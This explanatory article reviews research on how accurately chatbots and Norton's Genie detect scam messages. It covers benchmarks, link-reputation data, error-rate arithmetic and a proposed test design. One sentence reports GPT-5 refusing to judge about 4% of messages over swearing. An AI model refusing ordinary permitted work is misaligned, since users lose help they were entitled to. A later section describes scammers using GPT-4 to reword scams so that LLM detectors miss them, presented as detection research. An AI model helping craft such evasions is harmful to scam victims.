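Researchers at Northeastern University, Ariel University and Gen compared nine models in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*. They took 1,270 of their 2,742 messages from Reddit posts that asked whether something was a scam. They found another 615 by searching Google Images for phrases such as "fake delivery SMS", and recruited online workers to send in 857 screenshots. Software converted the images to text, and annotators labeled each message as a scam (1,295), clean (645)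 or uncertain (802). The researchers told each model to give every message one of these three labels and reply with only that label.

The table gives the results for five of the models. Llama is Meta's family of downloadable models, and the others come from OpenAI.

| Model | Overall score | Scams recognized | Clean messages recognized | Uncertain messages recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64.1% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% |
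| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 87.8% | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 91.9% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.3% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2% | 98.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

Llama 3 8B, a small model, labeled nearly everything a scam. This gave it the highest recall in the table but would have made it useless as a scam detector.

The best overall score was 64%, compared with the 47% that a program would get by always answering "scam". Much of the shortfall comes from the "uncertain" label, which annotators gave to the 29% of messages that even an expert couldn't judge without more information, such as the sender's email address. A model that got every scam and every clean message right but never answered "uncertain" would score only 71%. o1 was right about 81% of the messages that weren't labeled "uncertain".

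o1 may also not have been wrong about all the uncertain messages that it labeled as something else, since each was in fact either a scam or genuine. When o1 labeled one a scam, it may have been correct even if the annotators thought the text revealed too little to tell. Even so, a firm verdict on a message that an expert can't judge is a guess, and users would be better off knowing that. Norton did better in this respect when it returned "unknown" for the bare text about part-time work.

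The more serious problem is that chatbots often fail to recognize clean messages. The best model, o1, recognized 58% of them and called the rest scams or uncertain. The published results don't separate these two errors, so o1's false-alarm rate could be anything up to 42%.

Some of the labels may be wrong. The researchers asked the online workers for screenshots of legitimate messages, yet the annotators labeled 279 of the 857 as scams. Either many workers sent in scams without noticing or caring, or the annotators were too suspicious. If the annotators were too suspicious, some of the models' answers on these screenshots were correct but counted as mistakes.

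The wording of the prompt made a large difference for some models. Adding a list of twelve common signs of a scam raised the share of clean messages that GPT-4 Turbo recognized as clean from 11% to 57%, and the model also caught more of the scams. The same list slightly lowered o1's overall score. Elaborate prompts like those in Tom's Guide may therefore have helped older models, but there is less reason to expect them to help a strong one.

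No combination of the models' answers beat the simple prompt either, probably because the better models tended to agree with one another, even when they were wrong.

Detection also varied by type of scam. o1 recognized 120 of 121 package-delivery scams, so it would very likely have caught the held-package text. It did almost as well on fake invoices (83 of 84) and tech support scams (38 of 39), but recognized only 67 of 92 fraudulent online shops. The researchers suggest that shop scams are harder to detect because they can involve many web addresses that the model can't readily investigate, though adding outside ratings of the links to the prompt didn't reliably help.

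### Gen's part in the study

Four of the study's eight authors work for Gen. A security company that the paper doesn't name, almost certainly Gen, repeated part of the experiment on 59,991 of its own samples. Llama 3.1 70B scored 59.6% on these, close to its 61.0% on the public messages. Labeling every sample a scam would have scored 52%. The similar results suggest that the score on the smaller public sample wasn't due to chance, but outsiders can't repeat the check because the company's data are private.

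The same check included BERT, an older and much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on labeled examples from the public set. BERT scored 59% on other messages from that set and only 39% on the company's samples, well below the score for always answering "scam". It had learned to recognize the kinds of scam in its training examples, but this didn't carry over to the company's samples. If Genie's undisclosed model resembles BERT, Norton has to keep retraining it on new scams.

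The paper concludes that language models are not a "silver-bullet solution" for scam detection. That conclusion suits Gen, which sells a scam checker. But anyone can repeat the main test with the public messages, and the paper mentions Genie only in passing, as an early example of a chatbot that analyzes scams. The researchers didn't run Genie on the 2,742 messages. Gen could easily do so, and the result would reveal more about Genie's accuracy than anything Gen has published so far.

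### Scams that want a click and scams that want a reply

In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) studied a far larger collection of 175,430 scam exchanges that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025, mostly as screenshots of text messages and chats. They sort scams by the purpose of the scammer's opening message.

A link-based scam (Lu and Butler call it "click-based") tries to get the recipient to follow a link immediately, usually to a page that collects a password or card number. The held-package text is one example, and fake toll bills, bank alerts and prize notices usually work the same way. In a reply-based scam, the scammer first tries only to get a reply, then builds trust over a conversation before asking for money or personal information. Examples include fake job offers, romance scams and texts that seem to have reached the wrong number.

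Reports of reply-based scams roughly doubled each year from 2021 to 2025, while those of link-based scams grew by 57% a year. Much of that difference comes from the final year, when reports of romance scams rose from 2,050 to 39,162. That increase may partly reflect a change in what people posted or in how the researchers' software sorted it.

Lu and Butler imitated an ordinary user by asking four models, "Does this text look like a scam or not?", and told them to reply only "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM". GPT-5, the newest of the four, missed 18.8% of the scams. LLaMA 3.3 missed 6.9% and raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless conversations. LLaMA 4 Scout, a later Meta model, missed more than twice as many scams as LLaMA 3.3. Mistral Fraud, which its developer trained specifically to detect fraud, raised false alarms on 60.2% of the harmless conversations. Lu and Butler note that spam filters in use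 typically keep both kinds of error below 1%.

GPT-5 also refused to judge 6,149 messages, nearly 4% of the total, because of "inappropriate content" such as swearing. If those refusals count toward the 18.8%, GPT-5 was wrong about roughly 16% of the messages it did judge. Lu and Butler used GPT-5 through Microsoft's cloud service, which applies its own content filters, so the ChatGPT app might not refuse the same messages.

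The true rates of missed scams may be lower than these figures, because the study counts every exchange in its collection as a scam. One of its sources was the Reddit forum r/Scams, where many people post messages they aren't sure about. The Northeastern and Gen researchers took their Reddit messages from the same forum, and their annotators judged 118 of the 1,270 clean and another 436 uncertain. Some of GPT-5's "misses" were probably genuine messages that it classified correctly.

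The false-alarm rates, on the other hand, are probably lower than they would be in everyday use. Lu and Butler measured them on Topical-Chat, a collection of ordinary human conversations, and a model can easily tell small talk from a scam. People are far more likely to ask a chatbot about a delivery notice or a fraud alert from their bank, and genuine messages of that sort look much more like scams. LLaMA 3.3's 0.5% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it would mistake them for scams.

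In Lu and Butler's results, only Mistral Fraud frequently mistook harmless messages for malicious ones. The other three models had fairly low false-alarm rates, and their main fault was missing scams. The results therefore don't support the general claim in the paper's discussion that language models "remain overly sensitive" and frequently make this mistake.

The models misjudged wrong-number scams most often and also had trouble with romance scams. Postal and toll scams were among the easiest. Link-based scammers tend to reuse a script. The collection contains 2,646 copies of one notice about an undeliverable package, with little changed except the carrier's name. A wrong-number scam may open with a name and a greeting, and the conversation then depends on the recipient's answers. The request for money comes much later, often after the scammer has moved the victim to another app. At the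 start, the text may contain nothing that even a more capable model could detect, as with the "Are you free for coffee?" text that the standalone Genie app missed.

The Northeastern results seem more favorable, with o1 recognizing 14 of 15 romance scams, but 15 messages are too few to compare with a collection of tens of thousands. The messages people post for advice may also come from late in the conversation, when the scammer has already asked for something and the scam is easier to recognize.

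A checker that follows the whole conversation has more evidence to judge. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes one built around a language model. It first assesses the conversation after three messages, keeps a running summary, and reassesses every five messages if nothing seems wrong or every two if the threat is high. It looks for signs such as changes in the sender's story, requests for secrecy and attempts to move to another app. The system identified all 83 scams in a public collection of romance fraud and judged 97.8% of conversations correctly in a wider test covering eight types of scam. It also checks contact details online, so its scores don't apply to a chatbot working from the text alone. They do suggest that someone worried about a new online friend should paste in the entire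 exchange, not just the latest message. The scores don't show whether the system caught each scam early enough to warn the victim before they paid.

### Asking the same question again

*How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?* (Bartell, 2026) tested how consistent chatbots' answers are. It gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini the same 2,000 emails, some legitimate and some suspicious, with identical prompts in six separate runs. ChatGPT accepted every email but gave highly inconsistent scores and categories. Copilot processed fewer emails but was reliable and accurate on those it evaluated. Gemini often returned partial or malformed answers.

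The Northeastern and Gen researchers ran each model five times and counted the majority answer, which hides variation between runs. A user normally asks only once. If ChatGPT calls an email suspicious in four runs out of six, a third of the people who ask about that email will get the wrong impression, even though the majority answer is correct. Anyone who doubts an answer can ask again in a new conversation. If the second answer differs, that is a reason to treat the message as unresolved.

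### Newer models

Companies have since released successors to nearly all of these models. There seem to be no published scam-detection results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the accuracy of today's strongest chatbots on this task is unknown. The closest tests either use smaller models or have serious flaws.

The most recent study, *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, November 2026), tested four models on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. Three were the language models Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, Nemotron 3 Ultra from NVIDIA and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. The fourth, Jev, is a specialized model that returns a decision instead of prose. All four caught at least 92% of the phishing emails, but only 65% to 71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. Jev did best, and its figures work out to 15 missed phishing emails and 290 false alarms among 760 legitimate emails.

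These false alarms are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the models never saw the text of the emails. They received only the sender's address, the subject line, the length, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors, and whether the email had a link or an attachment. A careful person with the same information would also flag plenty of genuine email.

Malik and colleagues also compared the probability of phishing that the models reported with the actual share of phishing emails. For the three language models, the average gap was between 16 and 22 percentage points. The gap might be smaller for models that can read the whole email, but until someone shows that it is, a chatbot's claim to be 95% sure deserves little weight.

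Abnormal AI's *Behavioral AI vs. General-Purpose LLMs* compared the company's own email security product for businesses with several chatbot models on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 safe emails between March and June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, probably the strongest model with published results, flagged 54% of the attacks and recognized 40% of the safe emails as safe. Abnormal's product scored 99% on both.

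The comparison favors Abnormal's product. The company drew the emails from mail its system had already processed, and it describes the attacks as ones the system caught. The models also had to choose among four labels: attack, spam, graymail (unwanted but harmless bulk mail) and safe. If Claude called an attack "spam", the test counted it as a miss, although a user given that answer would probably have deleted the email.

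Abnormal's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports a "safe wrongly flagged" rate of 53.8% for Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and defines it as the share of flagged messages that were safe. By that definition, Haiku, which flagged 475 attacks, must also have flagged almost 3,500 safe emails, but the test had only 1,000. The figures are possible if they mean the share of safe emails that each model flagged. But then Opus flagged safe emails and attacks at almost the same rate, which is no better than chance, and Haiku flagged safe emails far more often than attacks. That is hard to believe of models that can read and explain an email, so a fault in the set-up or the table seems more likely.

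*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result for a much older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 97.25% detection accuracy on 381 emails, with no false alarms. The two tests used different emails, instructions and scoring. These differences must account for most of the gap, since Claude surely didn't become so much worse at reading email between 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

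Today's best models probably do better than o1 and GPT-5 did, since they are far more capable. But newer models aren't always better at detecting scams, as LLaMA 4 Scout's results showed, and fake shops may remain a weak point. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a November test in which Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky websites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When an answer included such a site, the chatbots warned the shopper away from it only 9% of the time and recommended it 57% of the time. Finding a shop is a different task from judging a suspicious message, though, and a chatbot may well be more careful when someone asks directly whether a site is a scam.

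### What a "safe" answer means

The chance that a "safe" answer is wrong depends on how often the chatbot misses scams and on what share of the messages people check are scams.

The rates Lu and Butler report for LLaMA 3.3, which are not Norton's, can serve as an example. Suppose people check 1,000 messages and 600 are scams. At a miss rate of 6.9%, the checker labels about 41 of the scams safe. It also labels 99.5% of the 400 genuine messages safe, or 398. About 9% of the 439 messages it labels safe are therefore scams. If only 100 of the 1,000 messages are scams, it labels about 7 scams and 896 genuine messages safe, and under 1% of its "safe" labels are wrong.

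Suppose a share *p* of the checked messages are scams, and a chatbot misses a share *m* of the scams and wrongly flags a share *f* of the legitimate messages. The share of cleared messages that are scams is then *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

| Scams among 1,000 checked messages | Scams called safe | Genuine messages called safe | Share of "safe" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 896 | 0.8% |
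| 450 | 31 | 547 | 5.4% |
| 600 | 41 | 398 | 9.4% |
| 860 | 59 | 139 | 30% |

The 450 roughly matches the share of uploads that Genie judged to be scams in Gen's January 2024 figures. The 860 comes from the Reddit posts in the Northeastern study, where annotators found 716 scams and 118 clean messages, excluding uncertain cases. People who post on a scam forum have usually seen something that worries them, so most of the messages they post are scams. A "safe" answer is less reliable the more reason a person already had to suspect the message. With the same checker and error rates, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time for someone who checks everything, but almost a third of the time for someone who checks only messages that already look like scams.

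The 6.9% is an average over all the scams in the collection. The models missed wrong-number scams more often than fake postal notices, so a "safe" verdict is less reliable for a friendly text from a stranger than for a parcel notice.

Warnings become less reliable when scams are rare. LLaMA 3.3's low false-alarm rate doesn't show this because it was measured on small talk. If 100 of 1,000 messages were scams, a checker with o1's rates from the Northeastern study would flag about 92 of them. In the worst case, where all its errors on clean messages were false alarms, it would also flag about 375 of the 900 genuine messages, and four out of five warnings would be wrong. If 600 of the 1,000 messages were scams, fewer than one in four warnings would be wrong.

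## What does Norton's link data add to the chatbot's own judgment?

Norton makes its case most directly in its article introducing the Claude version, under the heading "Why your AI assistant alone doesn't cut it". It accepts that a chatbot can reason about a suspicious message. It argues, without citing a test, that its own link ratings, phishing detection and threat data provide "insights that Claude or ChatGPT alone can't".

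The held-package text illustrates the argument for the claim. Its only web address is a bit.ly link, and a chatbot can't determine from the text alone where the link leads, how old the site behind it is, or whether anyone has reported it. Norton can find out, so it bases its verdict on evidence the chatbot lacks.

Norton's link data helps only if the chatbot can't get the same information itself and if having it makes verdicts more accurate. The first condition is less true than it was a few years ago, and the evidence on the second is mixed.

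### What a chatbot can look up for itself

ChatGPT and Claude can both open web pages now. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, Claude can fetch any address that the user has put into the conversation, which would include the bit.ly link. It can't read pages that depend on JavaScript to display their content, though, and it may get a stored copy instead of the current page. The guide also doesn't explain whether Claude learns the final address after a redirect. (The Claude app may have somewhat different limits.)

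ChatGPT is more restricted. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT opens a page automatically only if an independent web crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise it tries another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI designed this rule to stop attackers from stealing private data by putting it in a web address, but it also affects scam checks. A link that a scammer created this morning and sent only by text message is unlikely to be in the crawler's index. The user may then see a warning to make sure they trust the link, which doesn't help them decide whether it is a scam.

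Anyone can look up a domain's age in WHOIS, the public record of domain registrations, and so can a language model with the right tools. *ScamFerret* (2025), by Nakano, Koide and Chiba, describes a system in which a language model investigates a website by retrieving its registration record, its network records, the page itself and search results about it. The system in *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) also extracts redirect targets to investigate further and runs searches, for example on whether a domain is legitimate. Together, the two systems can do most of the link analysis that Norton describes.

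An ordinary chatbot doesn't come with all these tools. To prevent data leaks, Claude isn't allowed to open web addresses it makes up, so it can't build the address of a lookup page for the scammer's domain and open it. Claude might find the domain's registration date through a web search, or the user could look it up and paste it in.

Norton's claim is therefore right for a model that only reads text, and mostly right for ChatGPT when given a brand-new scam link. It is weaker for Claude with web access. Norton's private record of sites it has already assessed is the one thing a chatbot can't look up, and the record's value depends on how many scam sites it contains.

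### An experiment with link ratings

*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, the study that Gen employees co-wrote, assumes, as Norton does, that language models have no data of their own on whether links are safe. To supply that data, the researchers extracted the web addresses from each message, expanded the shortened ones, and treated any domain among the 10,000 most popular as probably safe. They looked up the rest on ScamAdviser, which scores how trustworthy websites are, and converted the scores into verdicts such as "Very Likely Unsafe". They added the verdicts to the prompt and told the model to answer "scam" if any link was unsafe.

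The table shows each model's results without the link verdicts and then with them.

| Model | Overall score | Scams recognized | "Scam" answers that were right | Clean messages recognized | Uncertain messages recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% → 52.7% | 87.8% → 49.3% | 65.8% → 80.1% | 32.9% → 47.8% | 42.3% → 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% → 61.9% | 91.9% → 67.9% | 61.4% → 75.3% | 42.6% → 63.3% | 25.9% → 51.2% |
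| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.3% → 35.9% | 82.9% → 10.5% | 66.8% → 81.0% | 11.0% → 56.3% | 53.1% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2% → 54.1% | 98.5% → 78.7% | 48.3% → 60.9% | 1.9% → 42.3% | 4.4% → 23.9% |

With the link verdicts, GPT-4o recognized only half of the scams, but its warnings were more often correct. These figures imply that it called about 1,730 messages scams without the link data and about 800 with it. Llama 3.1 70B's overall score barely changed because it recognized about 310 fewer scams but about 340 more clean and uncertain messages. The link verdicts made all eight models other than o1 better at recognizing clean messages, but made seven of them worse at recognizing scams.

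The loss is a little less alarming than it looks, because GPT-4o labeled most of the scams it missed "uncertain", and a sensible user would leave those messages alone. It missed about 660 scams but gave only about 260 wrong "clean" answers, so at least 400 of the missed scams must have been labeled "uncertain". With link data, however, the share of "clean" answers that were right fell from 81% to 54%.

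It is odd that extra evidence would make a model worse, and the paper doesn't explain it beyond calling the results "not promising". The most likely reason, though this is a guess, is that the models treated the link's rating as a rating of the whole message. For example, a fake recruiter may send a genuine WhatsApp link, and a model given a "safe" rating for that link may give less weight to signs that the job offer is a scam.

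The prompt may have encouraged this because it included instructions for unsafe links but not for other cases. Some models may have treated any message without an unsafe link as not a scam. That would help explain GPT-4 Turbo's drop to 10.5%, which a few inaccurate ratings would be unlikely to cause. Some ratings probably were inaccurate, though, because the Reddit posts dated from early 2024 and many of the scam sites may have gone offline before the researchers looked them up. The software that read the screenshots could also have garbled some of the addresses.

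None of this measures Norton's own system. The ratings came from ScamAdviser, and the models, which are now old, got a short verdict on each link without the redirects, domain history or reviews that Norton says it considers. According to SecurityBrief UK, Norton presents its ChatGPT app as broader than a link-reputation check because Genie also assesses language and intent. Genie therefore combines the two kinds of evidence before the chatbot sees a result, and may do it better than GPT-4o did from a one-line instruction.

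The experiment still points to a risk for Norton. If Genie rates a message safe mainly because its link is harmless, Claude or ChatGPT could drop a well-founded suspicion about the wording. Gen could have run the same experiment with Norton's data instead of ScamAdviser's, which would have tested its claim far better.

### When the model sees only the address

In *FraudSMSWalker*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is given a web address but no rating of it. Their dataset pairs 699 text messages in Chinese and English with the pages they link to; 332 pairs are fraudulent and 367 are genuine. In one experiment, they gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus model saved copies of the pages, with the web addresses either visible or hidden.

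Qwen recognized 30% of the frauds and 83% of the genuine cases when the addresses were hidden. When they were visible, it recognized 76% of the frauds but only 26% of the genuine cases, and its overall accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. It often treated any domain that didn't look official as a sign of fraud. Seeing the addresses made Qwen more likely to call something a scam, whereas ScamAdviser's verdicts made GPT-4o less likely to. In both experiments, the link information changed this tendency more than it helped the model tell scams from genuine messages.

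Qwen's mistakes support part of Norton's argument. Many honest companies use unfamiliar domains for deliveries and payments, and a model can't tell from the address alone which ones are honest. Reputation data is supposed to help with this, and ScamAdviser's verdicts helped the models in the Gen study recognize clean messages. These results suggest that Norton's link data might do more good by preventing false alarms than by catching hidden threats, the purpose Norton advertises.

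Nine models also judged poorly when Zhou and colleagues let them browse the live pages with the addresses hidden. GPT-5.5 recognized 65% of the frauds and 30% of the genuine cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized 65% and 21%. Calling every case genuine would have been more accurate overall than any of the nine models. The models tended to treat ordinary login forms, payment fields and pages that failed to load as evidence of fraud.

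The false-alarm rates should be lower in everyday use, because many of the genuine pages in the collection closely resemble scam pages. But human reviewers given the same evidence, plus some private notes on each case, agreed with the collection's labels 98% of the time after discussion. The pages contained enough evidence to judge them by, and the models used it badly.

In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 a collection of confirmed scam messages to consult, each labeled with its warning signs. False alarms fell from 17.2% to 3.5%, and missed scams from 7.3% to 5.8%. The improvement is large, but the experiment was preliminary and used artificial scam messages. The examples in the collection contain the words "[FAKE LINK]" where a web address would be. If the test messages did too, ChatGPT could have identified the scams from those words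 alone. There were also no real links to look up, so the result supports giving chatbots outside evidence in general but doesn't show that link data helps.

### How many scam links are on a list?

A stored list of dangerous links can help only if it includes the link being checked. Lu, Butler and colleagues tested this for the Reddit scams by looking up 31,288 links on VirusTotal, a service that combines the assessments of more than 70 security products, including Gen's Avast.

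VirusTotal had no analysis for 22,344 of the links, or 71%. Of the 8,944 it had analyzed, no product had ever flagged 5,729 (64%) as malicious. At least one product had flagged the other 3,215, about one in ten of all the links. Coverage was worse for recent scams. VirusTotal had never analyzed 90% of the links from 2025.

When a list covers so few scams, a clear result is little reassurance. Suppose people check 100 links, of which 60 lead to scams, and the list contains six of those and no honest sites. Of the 94 links that aren't on the list, 54 are scams, so a clear result lowers the chance that a link is a scam only from 60% to about 57%.

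The real coverage is probably better than one in ten. The software that Lu and colleagues used read the links from screenshots, and if it misread a character, the correct address would not have reached VirusTotal. Some of the links were also harmless, since scam messages can include genuine Google or Facebook addresses. And Norton's data may include sites that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal. In other tests, Norton 360 passed the fake-shop test from AV-Comparatives, but Norton Safe Web at first missed most of the scam sites in the *ReDence* study.

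Following a link when the user asks about it avoids much of this problem, because it can work the first time anyone sees the link. A scammer can create any number of short links to the same page at almost no cost. A list of links needs a separate entry for each, but a checker that expands them reaches the same page every time. Lu and colleagues also recommend analyzing short links and redirects directly instead of relying only on reputation scores, which may lag behind new scams.

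After expanding a link, the checker still has to judge the site. A site that went up yesterday has no reputation or reviews, but it has a registration date, so of the signals Norton lists, domain history should be the most useful against a new scam.

Many scams contain no link for Norton to check. Lu and colleagues extracted fewer than one link for every five exchanges in their collection. They will have missed some, because people crop and blur their screenshots, but half of the collection is reply-based scams, which don't need a link at the start. When these scams do include a link, it often leads to WhatsApp or Telegram. Both are genuine services, so the link's destination reveals little about the sender.

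### What the Malwarebytes connector added

The Malwarebytes connector makes it easier to see what a database contributes, because it checks links, phone numbers and email addresses and leaves Claude to judge the message's wording. It has six tools, including one that looks up when and how someone registered a domain. Pogorelec tried it on two screenshots.

Claude based its warning about the speeding-fine text on the sender's country code and the pressure to act (the message was presented as a third warning). Claude could read both from the screenshot. The database had no record of the number, so it added nothing to Claude's judgment in this case.

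In Pogorelec's later test of Norton, the tool was right about the speeding-fine text, but Claude had already recognized a very similar one without Norton's help.

With the two IKEA delivery updates, the connector showed where one of the short links led, which Claude couldn't have read from the image. The stored ratings didn't help with either screenshot, and the live redirect check helped with only one of the two links because the other was offline. Two screenshots prove little, but this result is what the figures from Lu and colleagues would suggest.

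### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test of Norton's claim would give the same messages to the same chatbot with and without the Norton tool. Nobody seems to have published one. It wouldn't be hard to run, since the Claude connector is free and works without a Norton account.

The chatbot should have web access in both conditions, with and without Norton. If the tester switched web access off, Norton would get credit for anything the chatbot could have found by opening the link itself. A third condition, with neither web access nor Norton, would show how well the chatbot detects scams from the text alone.

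The messages would have to be new, because scam sites disappear quickly and a dead link puts Norton at an unfair disadvantage. Ideally, volunteers would forward suspicious messages on the day they arrived, and the tester would run every condition within the hour. The genuine messages should be real delivery notices, bank alerts and payment reminders rather than small talk. The tester would also need to establish independently which messages were scams, for instance by asking the supposed sender, since relying on Norton's verdicts would make Norton correct by definition.

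Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so each message should be tested several times under each condition, each time in a new conversation. The tester should record Norton's card and the chatbot's final advice separately. Otherwise, if the chatbot misreported a correct verdict from Norton, the mistake would look like Norton's.

The chatbot judges every message both with and without Norton, so only the messages on which the results differ matter for the comparison. Let *b* be the number of scams the chatbot catches only with Norton, and *c* the number it catches only without Norton. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). If the tool made no difference, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time.

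Suppose the chatbot misses 10% of scams alone and 5% with Norton. In a test with 400 scams, adding Norton might lead the chatbot to catch 28 it had missed and miss 8 it had caught. Squaring the difference between those counts and dividing by their sum gives 20²/36, or about 11, which is a clear result. With 100 scams, the counts might be 7 and 2, which give 5²/9, or about 2.8. That isn't enough to rule out chance, even though Norton has halved the misses. A useful test therefore needs several hundred scams, and a similar number of genuine messages to measure false alarms.

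The tester should also report results separately for messages with and without links. If the improvement comes from Norton's link data, it should appear mainly in messages with links. If the tool helps just as much with a job offer or wrong-number text with no link, the benefit must come from something else, such as Genie's analysis of the wording. If it helps with neither kind of message, a user with web access switched on would not need the tool.

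## How can a scam get past the check?

Norton has published some of the signs Genie looks for, including urgency, impersonation and requests for sensitive information. Scammers can leave most of these out, put the scam on a website with a spotless reputation, or start with a harmless message. Sometimes the chatbot itself suggests the fraudulent site.

### Rewording the message

*Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) measured how much rewording helps a scammer. Its dataset has about 1,200 messages: 530 ordinary scams, 544 genuine messages, and 126 scams that GPT-4 had rewritten to sound calmer and more professional. For instance, GPT-4 turned a clumsy job offer in the name of the oil company Chevron into a polite description of a paid summer internship with mentoring, but kept the request for the applicant's CV.

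The table shows how three models did on ordinary scams and then on reworded ones. Each model's prompt included a few examples of ordinary scams.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% → 79% | 82% → 67% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% → 68% | 85% → 72% | 62% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% → 62% | 85% → 70% | 62% → 58% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 18% of the ordinary scams and 33% of the reworded ones. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy barely changed, but the share of scams it caught fell by 13 percentage points. Claude and Llama have identical figures for ordinary scams in the paper, which may be a copying error, because their results for separate types of scam differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo's miss rate fell to 23% when the researchers included reworded scams among the examples in the prompt.

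All three models were small or dated even in December 2024, and today's models may be much harder to fool. The study also didn't test whether the reworded messages would still work on people. Scammers create urgency because it stops victims from thinking, so a scammer who drops it to get past a checker may lose some victims.

The finding still matters for Genie because some of its published verdicts rely on the same signs. Genie passed the Black Friday email partly because it had no suspicious urgency and no request for sensitive information, and a careful scammer could write an email with neither. Link analysis is the better defense because the short link in the held-package text leads to the same page however politely a scammer rewrites the message.

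Another defense is to train the checker on reworded scams. *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does so and checks messages in two stages. First, four simple classifiers, which sort messages by statistical patterns, vote on each message. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, the message goes to a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 20,000 messages, split equally among ordinary scams, reworded scams and genuine messages.

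On the reworded scams from the 2024 study, the trained Llama model alone was 87% accurate. The whole system was 90% accurate, with 85% recall and 95% precision. It was also faster because the simple classifiers handled most cases. On a laptop, it took 0.83 seconds per message, compared with 1.91 seconds for the Llama model alone.

The new system's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably closer to seven points than 12. The paper reports a score of 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same task, but the team's own 2024 paper reported 83% on what appears to be the same test.

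A bigger reason to be careful with the 90% is that the test messages probably resembled the training messages closely. Both sets came from the same kinds of public sources, the team used nearly the same instructions to reword the scams, and a short note to somebody called Ashley about a meeting appears among the published examples of both. One of the four simple classifiers, which labels a message by finding the most similar messages in its training data, scored 86% by itself, almost as much as the trained language model. That is surprisingly high for such a basic method on disguised scams, unless the two sets were very similar. If many messages overlap, the system's score partly reflects memorization. On two other message collections, the trained Llama model scored 88% and 82%.

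Scam Shield also did much better on some types of scam than others, catching at least 97% of finance, loan and pet-sale scams but only 77% of lottery scams and 73% of romance scams. Chang and colleagues suggest that romance scams are harder to catch because they rely on emotion and often don't mention money. Gen could train Genie in a similar way on far more scams, but romance scams would likely still be harder to catch.

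### A scam on a genuine address

People are often advised to check that a web address belongs to the company it claims to. *How Criminals Abuse Claude’s Own Website to Spread Malware* (Moravec, 2026), written by a threat analyst at Gen, describes a case in which the address passed that test.

A Mac user who searches Google for Claude's desktop app might see an ad at the top of the results that criminals have paid for. The ad opens a page on claude.ai, Anthropic's own domain, with Claude's logo and almost the same headline as the real download page. The padlock in the browser is genuine too. The only warning is a thin banner that labels the content user-generated and unverified, which someone in a hurry to install the app could easily miss.

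The page gives friendly instructions for copying a command and pasting it into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands. It has no file to download. A user who follows the instructions installs Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. It can also replace the desktop apps of the wallet makers Ledger and Trezor with fakes. When opened, a fake app prompts the user for the wallet's recovery phrase, and anyone with that phrase can take the cryptocurrency.

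Claude lets people share their conversations and Artifacts at addresses on claude.ai. Artifacts are pages and small apps made with Claude. The criminals used both kinds of shared content, so they didn't have to break into Anthropic's systems. A separate campaign did much the same to Windows users with different malware.

Gen, which sells protection against such attacks, isn't the only organization to have found them. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, describes Google ads that led to a shared page on chatgpt.com. The page displayed a false outage message for ChatGPT's website and offered malware disguised as the desktop app. *The AI Attack Surface*, by the security company Huntress, reports incidents over nine months in which attackers used shared AI content and sponsored search results.

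Someone who installs AI tools only from confirmed vendor domains could still have ended up on the malicious page, because claude.ai is a vendor domain. Sophos, another security company, calls this otherwise good precaution the "earliest and best defense".

A scam checker can make the same mistake. If someone gave Genie the address of the fake download page, the domain's age and reputation would both make the page look safer, even though the domain belongs to Anthropic and someone else wrote the page. The earlier example of a Facebook link has the same problem. To get the right answer, Genie would have to read the page and detect that a supposed download page has instructions for visitors to run a command. It might also get the right answer from a screenshot of the instructions, because it would then be checking the instructions rather than the domain.

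Even this isn't a perfect test, because developers sometimes distribute genuine software through a command too. It is safest to skip the ad and reach the download page from the company's own home page. Huntress also recommends ad blockers, which would have removed the first step in the claude.ai case.

The larger difficulty is that the victims had no reason to ask for a check. They had searched for an app and found what looked like its official website.

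### What the user leaves out

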